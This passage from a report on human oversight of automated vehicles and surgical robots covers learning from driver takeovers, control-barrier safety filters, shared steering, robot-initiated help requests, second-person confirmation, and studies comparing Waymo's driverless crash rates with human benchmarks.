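Imitating the takeovers directly helped overall, so even imperfect takeovers contain useful examples. Adjusting the takeovers before imitating them helped more. Direct imitation appeared to make the software slightly worse at handling vehicles that cut in and at passing obstacles, but the drop for obstacles amounts to one scene out of about 49.

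The long time shifts seem to have mattered most. In a separate comparison, the success rate was 75.25% when the corrections moved earlier by only 0.5 seconds, 75.93% with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds, and 81.48% with shifts of up to 2.5 seconds. This suggests that many drivers took over well after the best moment, although chance differences between training runs may explain part of the jump.

In one scene, a pedestrian stepped into the car's path. With the original software, the car braked at only about 2.5 m/s² and hit the pedestrian. After retraining, it braked sooner and harder, reaching about 3.8 m/s², and slowed almost to a stop.

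Engineers can also train a robot on the seconds before a takeover without making up an earlier correction. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained driving software that generates a short written instruction before it chooses a movement. They did not know the correct movement for the second before each takeover, so for that second they trained the software only on an instruction that fitted the coming danger, such as stopping to avoid a collision. They then improved the instructions with reinforcement learning in reconstructed scenes. The average time to collision was 11.76% longer than for an earlier system of the same type. All the tests were in a simulator, and the takeovers were made by a program with complete information about the traffic, so they were probably more consistent than a human driver's.

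### Why the retrained software still needs testing

Offline learning adds no danger on the road during training, because drivers and other road users already faced the risk when the original takeovers happened. Engineers can discard a bad policy before it controls a car, but road users are at risk again once the company installs the new policy.

The reconstructed scenes can't fully measure that risk, because the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. If the retrained software brakes earlier, the simulated driver behind does not respond, so the simulator may record a crash that a real driver would have avoided. It may also miss a crash, for example if a real pedestrian would have changed direction when the car slowed. Waymo's engineers used a model of human responses to reduce the same problem in their simulations.

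All the test scenes also came from takeovers, where something had often gone wrong, so they do not show how often the new software brakes or swerves unnecessarily in ordinary traffic. A policy that has learned to act earlier might make these mistakes more often. The success checks also leave out near misses and harsh braking.

The problem that Ross and colleagues described applies here too. The recordings contain the states the old policy reached. Once the new policy drives differently, it will reach states missing from the recordings, and its mistakes there can build up. Simulation can reveal some of these mistakes, but only if it reproduces those states accurately.

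Even in simulation, the retrained software failed in 108 of the 587 scenes. The scenes were unusually difficult, so this is not a crash rate for normal driving. Ren and colleagues report no road tests of the retrained software, but they suggest that manufacturers could send such updates to cars wirelessly. A company could limit the harm from an undetected error by testing the update on a closed track and then releasing it to a few supervised cars. However, the people in those cars would again have to notice mistakes and take over in time.

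## Can design make an imprecise intervention harmless?

Engineers can make many imprecise interventions harmless if the machine can check the command against something it measures, such as the distance to an obstacle. They can do much less when the overseer supplies a fact that the machine cannot check. The most radical design leaves people out of urgent decisions.

### Correcting a command before it reaches the brakes

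A safety filter compares each command with a stated safety limit and changes the command only if it would break that limit. Many filters use a control barrier function, a function whose value is positive while the machine is safe and reaches zero at that limit. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017) set out the method in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* and applied it to cruise control and lane keeping.

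For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, a suitable function is

h = d − v²/(2a)

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the car's speed and a is its hardest braking. The value of h is the road that would be left over if the car braked fully from now on. The filter then picks the acceleration u that is nearest to the human's command and satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The constant α sets how fast the margin may shrink. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so in the model the car never uses up its margin. For this car, h changes at the rate −v(1 + u/a), so the condition becomes

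u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

Suppose the obstacle is 20 m ahead, the car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), its hardest braking is 7 m/s² and α is 1 per second. The car needs 16.1 m to stop, so the margin h is 3.9 m. The overseer presses the accelerator by mistake and commands +2 m/s², which would shrink the margin at 19.3 m/s. The filter lets it shrink at no more than αh, or 3.9 m/s. To meet this limit, the car must brake at about 5.2 m/s² or harder, so the filter replaces the overseer's command with braking at that rate. If the overseer had braked at 6 m/s², the filter would not have changed the command.

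At 40 m from the obstacle, the same filter would let the car accelerate at 2 m/s², because there is still time to brake. A more cautious designer might set α to 0.5, but the filter would then brake at 1.4 m/s² even at 40 m, which is more than twice the car's stopping distance. With α at 2, it would brake at only 3.3 m/s² at 20 m and have to brake harder later.

The guarantee holds only if the numbers in the formula are correct. On a wet road where the tyres allow braking at only 4 m/s², the car needs 28 m to stop. A filter that still assumes 7 m/s² will calculate a positive margin at 20 m, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 8 m/s (29 km/h) even if it brakes as hard as it can. A 0.3-second brake delay would also use up the whole margin, since the car covers 4.5 m in that time.

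A filter that makes the car brake hard enough for an obstacle ahead doesn't stop an overseer from braking too hard for a shadow. To protect the vehicle behind, engineers can add a second function that limits braking when the road ahead is clear. But the two limits can conflict. If the obstacle requires braking of at least 5.2 m/s² and the car behind can tolerate only 2 m/s², no command satisfies both, so the designer has to decide in advance which limit takes priority.

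Automatic emergency braking, which many cars already have, is a simpler relative of this filter. According to Waymo's safety data page, it roughly halves crashes in which a car hits the one ahead. It can also compensate for a missed intervention. Uber had switched off the test car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving before the Tempe crash. The National Transportation Safety Board reported that Volvo, which made the car, later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with the system on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

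A filter in the vehicle also works without waiting for a data link, so it suits remote driving. It could stop a slow car short of a fence or a parked SUV, as long as the sensors detect the object and the software does not discard the detection.

### Sharing the steering

In shared steering, the software and the driver both turn the wheel. The driver feels the software's input as a force on the wheel and can overpower it by pushing harder. A sudden twitch therefore meets resistance, but the driver can still turn the wheel deliberately.

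In *Sharing Control With Haptics*, Mulder, Abbink and Boer (2012) tested shared steering with 42 people in a driving simulator. On bends, the largest deviation from the intended path was 11% smaller with shared steering than with manual steering, and drivers reversed the wheel 16% less often. When the software steered alone, the deviation was 35% smaller. Shared steering therefore gives up some precision to keep the driver active, which is worthwhile only if the driver is likely to be needed.

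Software can also hand over the steering gradually, for example by steadily reducing its share from 100% to zero over three seconds while the driver's share rises. In the earlier example of a 500 m bend at 30 m/s, a driver who supplied only half the necessary steering reached the lane line 1.4 seconds after an abrupt handover. With the gradual handover, the car takes about 2.6 seconds, so the driver has nearly twice as long to notice the drift.

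Drivers seem to need such a period. In *Motor learning affects car-to-driver handover in automated vehicles*, Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016) had people take back the wheel of a real car on a test track. When the steering response had changed since they last drove, their first movements differed significantly from normal, even though they knew about the change. The experiment did not test whether gradual transfer would help.

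The same dilution weakens a correct emergency manoeuvre. If a driver on a straight road swerves hard enough to accelerate the car sideways at 4 m/s², the car moves 2 m sideways in the first second. With the three-second transfer, and the software steering straight ahead, it moves only about 0.2 m. A designer can let a hard turn of the wheel cancel the transfer, but a startled driver may turn the wheel just as hard by mistake.

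### Smaller movements and forbidden regions in surgery

Surgical robots can shrink the surgeon's hand movements before the instruments copy them. At a ratio of 5 to 1, a 10 mm slip at the handles moves the instrument 2 mm. Many systems also filter out hand tremor.

*Dexterity enhancement with robotic surgery* (Moorthy, Munz and colleagues, 2004) compared robotic with ordinary keyhole stitching and found that motion scaling, tremor filtering and jointed instruments together improved dexterity by nearly 50%. The comparison does not show how much of this came from scaling alone. Scaling also means that the surgeon's hands have to move five times as far to reach a bleeding vessel, and it does not prevent a surgeon from cutting the wrong tube.

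Forbidden regions can prevent some positioning errors. The surgeon marks on a scan where the tool may go, and the robot resists when the tool reaches the boundary. In *Hands-on robotic unicompartmental knee replacement*, Cobb, Henckel and colleagues (2006) report a randomised trial of such a robot involving 28 knees. The surgeon pushed the cutter by hand, and the robot held it within the planned volume of bone. All the knees in the robot group were within 2° of the planned alignment, compared with 40% in the conventional group. The robotic operations took longer.

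Bone suits this method because it is rigid and the surgical team can hold it still. If the bone moves after the team matches it to the scan, the boundary will be in the wrong place, and the robot may keep the cutter out of diseased bone and let it into healthy tissue. Soft organs change shape throughout an operation, and on a road the forbidden regions include other people, who can move at any time.

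### Robots that request help early

Filters and forbidden regions act on a command after the person has given it. A robot can also be designed to ask for help before the critical moment, so that the person has time to give a good command.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, developed a method called AIM. It works as follows:

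1. An expert monitors the robot during its first two trips and takes over when necessary.
2. The software learns to score the robot's actions by how likely the expert would be to intervene. It learns a score of −1 for the expert's own action and +1 for a robot action that differs from it by more than a set amount.
3. A second training rule passes high scores backwards in time, so an action that will soon lead to trouble also scores highly.
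4. From then on, the robot requests help when the score of its intended action exceeds a threshold, set so that about 5% of the actions in its own driving records score higher.
5. The robot takes control back when its intended action is again close to the expert's, and it learns from what the expert did in between.

With older methods, a robot requests help when several copies of its policy disagree. In a simulated drive shown by Cai and colleagues, a car ahead suddenly turned right. The copies largely agreed, so the older method did not predict the danger, but it led the robot to request help at a bend it could already handle. AIM's requests matched the expert's judgement better in both places.

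They compared the methods in a driving simulator after 2,000 steps of expert involvement:

| Method | Who decides when the expert steps in | Success on new routes |
|---|---|---|
| AIM | Robot | 82% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | Robot | 60% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | Robot | 58% |
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 61% |
| Behavioural cloning | Nobody; the expert drives throughout | 33% |

The expert succeeded on 84% of routes. AIM's success rate fell to 57% without the rule that passes scores backwards, so much of its advantage comes from anticipating trouble.

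The comparison with HG-DAgger depends on how one counts the expert's effort. HG-DAgger's 2,000 steps include all the time the expert spent watching, while AIM's include only the steps when the expert was in control. The AIM robot also drove about 5,800 steps by itself, mostly with nobody watching. This saves the expert's attention, but on a real road nobody would have been ready to prevent a crash that the robot did not anticipate.

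The experts in these driving tests were all trained neural networks that could take over within a single step of the simulation and were never distracted. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no real people and assumed the expert acts correctly. A human driver needs nearly three seconds on average to take over, so at 30 m/s the request would have to come more than 80 m before the danger, and much earlier for slow drivers.

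Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, describe a system that tries to look ahead more directly. It simulates the next few steps and calculates a risk signal:

F = β × (predicted chance of a safety violation) + (1 − β) × (uncertainty of the prediction)

The weight β lies between 0 and 1. The car gives up control when F exceeds a threshold, which falls when the car's recent predictions have been poor. In an invented example, β is 0.6, the chance of a violation is 0.3 and the uncertainty is 0.5, so F is 0.38. The policy keeps driving on a familiar road where the threshold is 0.6, but the car hands over control if the threshold drops to 0.3 in an unfamiliar place.

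Hu and colleagues report fewer safety violations in simulated driving and in tests with a small ground robot. In their design, the "expert" that takes control may be a person, a set of fixed rules or another trained policy. A car could therefore hand control to a person when it has ten seconds to spare and to the fixed rules when it has only half a second.

### When the machine is wrong and the person is right

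A filter overrides the human when its sensor readings conflict with the human's command, which is dangerous if a sensor fails. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising off Western Australia when its flight-control computers received false readings of the angle between the wings and the airflow. Software meant to keep pilots from stalling the aircraft pushed the nose down. The captain reported that when he pulled back on the stick, nothing seemed to happen at first. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, the incident injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew members.

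A filter's rule can also be wrong for the situation even when the sensors work perfectly. A driver trapped between the lowered barriers of a railway crossing should drive through the barrier, which is built to break. A filter that treats every object ahead as solid would keep the car on the tracks.

Designers can provide an override for such cases, but people may then override the filter by mistake. Requiring a long press or a second control makes accidental overrides less likely but also slows down justified ones. The delay may be acceptable for a surgeon who has paused, but a driver on the tracks may not have time.

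When the assistant gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus, the car could measure its distance from the bus but could not use a braking formula to determine whether the bus's signals were on. A rule could keep the car stationary whenever its software detected possible active signals, regardless of the assistant's answer, but the car might then wait behind a parked bus until somebody came to move the car.

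### Asking a second person

A company can require two assistants to agree before the car acts on their answer. Suppose the software estimates a 30% chance that a bus's signals are on, and each assistant answers wrongly 1% of the time. If one assistant answers "No", the chance that the signals are on falls to about 43 in 10,000. If a second assistant independently gives the same answer, it falls to less than one in 10,000.

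The same blurred image can mislead two assistants, so their errors are not independent. If half of all errors come from images that would mislead anyone, about 22 of the 10,000 agreed answers would still be wrong, so the second assistant would remove only about half of the errors.

Many hospitals have tested this idea by requiring two nurses to check a dose. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li and colleagues observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses to children. Where the rules required a double check, doses checked by two nurses were not clearly less likely to contain an error than doses checked by only one. The second nurse usually knew the first nurse's result. A robotaxi company would do better to hide the first assistant's answer from the second and, if possible, show the second a different camera view.

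Confirmation also takes time. A ten-second wait only delays a car stopped behind a school bus, but a car moving at 15 m/s travels another 150 m in that time. Even a stationary car may be in danger if it is on a railway crossing or in a fast lane.

The company can limit the delay by asking for confirmation only when an answer would let the car proceed. At a school bus, it would ask for confirmation of a "No" but not a "Yes".

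### Taking people out of urgent decisions

In a Level 4 car, the software handles emergencies, and people help only afterwards or when the car can wait. Giving the overseer no controls keeps them from swerving into a motorcyclist, but also from preventing a crash.

A simple comparison shows when this exchange is worthwhile. Let r be the number of crashes per million miles that the software would have on its own, s the share of them that an overseer would prevent, and m the number that the overseer's own interventions would cause. The overseer reduces crashes only if

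s × r > m

With invented values of 4 for r, 0.5 for s and 0.3 for m, the overseer prevents two crashes and causes 0.3. If better software lowers r to 0.5, the overseer prevents only 0.25 crashes and still causes 0.3. In practice, s would probably fall too, because people watch less carefully when they seldom need to act. Waymo's safety drivers were still preventing more than half of the predicted contacts in 2019, so removing them too early would have made the cars less safe.

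Some vehicles no longer have the controls a person would need to take over. In July 2026, US regulators cleared Amazon's Zoox to charge for rides in vehicles without steering wheels once it has state and local approval, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). The regulators had also proposed allowing robotaxis without brake pedals, but had not yet decided. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that Zoox had not provided detailed evidence that its vehicles could operate safely.

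This design depends heavily on the minimal risk condition, which can itself cause harm. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 6 m as it tried to pull over. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responds after a crash. A person who could see her under the car would have kept it still, but would have needed to understand the scene and respond within seconds.

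Many cars may also stop at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars met large numbers of dead traffic lights. The software could treat these junctions as four-way stops, but it sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, so the fleet still depended on people even though the design kept them out of emergencies. Waymo said the surge in requests delayed the answers and added to congestion.

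### The crash record of driverless cars

The best evidence for this design comes from Waymo, whose robotaxis have driven many millions of miles with nobody in the driver's seat. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), by Waymo's own researchers, is the newest peer-reviewed study behind the company's published safety figures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, has since made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which has not yet passed peer review.

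| | Kusano and colleagues | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 56.7 million, to January 2025 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Crashes counted | Any reported injury; any airbag deployment; suspected serious injury or worse | Any crash that a reasonable person would have reported to the police |
| Human benchmark | Police-reported crashes per mile on the same types of road in the same places, with a correction for unreported injury crashes | Police-reported crashes per mile in the same urban areas, without motorways or a correction |
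| Main result | Significantly lower rates for all three outcomes | 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes |

In the peer-reviewed study, the largest improvement was at junctions, where injury crashes between vehicles were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, also suggests an improvement in junction and single-vehicle crashes.

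Waymo has since published figures for the 271.3 million miles driven to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The company used the peer-reviewed methods, but the new figures have not been peer reviewed.

The size of the improvement depends on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from location, since Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most and where people crash more often. This adjustment is reasonable but relies on a model. On the simpler benchmark, Waymo's overall crash rate was 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 76% lower in Phoenix.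 In Austin, where there were few miles to compare, it was 3% higher.

Time of day could also matter, because human drivers crash more often at night. Waymo's main benchmark uses annual mileage, so it cannot adjust for this. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues set out to build benchmarks that can.

Teoh and colleagues caution that they had to judge from short, partly censored descriptions whether a person would have reported each crash. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes they counted, the Waymo car had no occupants to injure. Their human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it without being as safe as a careful driver. They could not calculate rates for other companies, which publish little or no mileage data.

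Neither study can show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Human drivers in the comparison by Teoh and colleagues were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or 1.1 in 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had none in that period, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as the human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of the same result. Waymo says that even its much larger total is too small to test deaths separately.

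Phil Koopman, an independent specialist in self-driving car safety, makes a more basic criticism in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He argues that if the school-bus violations began with new software, the earlier miles were in effect driven by a different driver and did not predict how the new software would behave. If the fault had been there all along, he asks why Waymo had not found it or fixed it. He roughly estimates that Waymo's cars broke school-bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. A crash rate does not include illegal passes that hit nobody, so the cars can have a good crash record and still repeat a dangerous mistake.

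These weaknesses are unlikely to explain a reduction this large, which two teams found with different methods. Waymo's cars achieved it with no one on board or at a remote desk who could brake in an emergency. The result applies only to Waymo's software on city streets, since both studies left out motorways. It does not support removing the driver from a Level 2 car, whose software relies on that driver to notice hazards.

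### What crash rates cannot show about remote help

These crash rates describe Waymo's software and its remote assistants together. Waymo credits remote assistance with part of its ability to expand safely, but no comparable fleet drove the same roads without it, so the assistants may have prevented many crashes, made little difference or caused a few.

The federal crash database is of little help. Its single category for remote staff does not distinguish those who drive from those who advise. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, every driverless crash recorded with a remote operator or assistant involved a Cruise car. Waymo's driverless crashes are recorded with no operator, although the company uses remote assistance. Researchers therefore cannot use the operator field to find Waymo crashes that happened just after an assistant gave advice.

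To measure the value of remote help, a company would need to record every request, its answer and whether the answer was correct. It could then simulate what the car would have done with no answer, or with the opposite answer, much as Waymo did for its safety drivers' takeovers in 2019.
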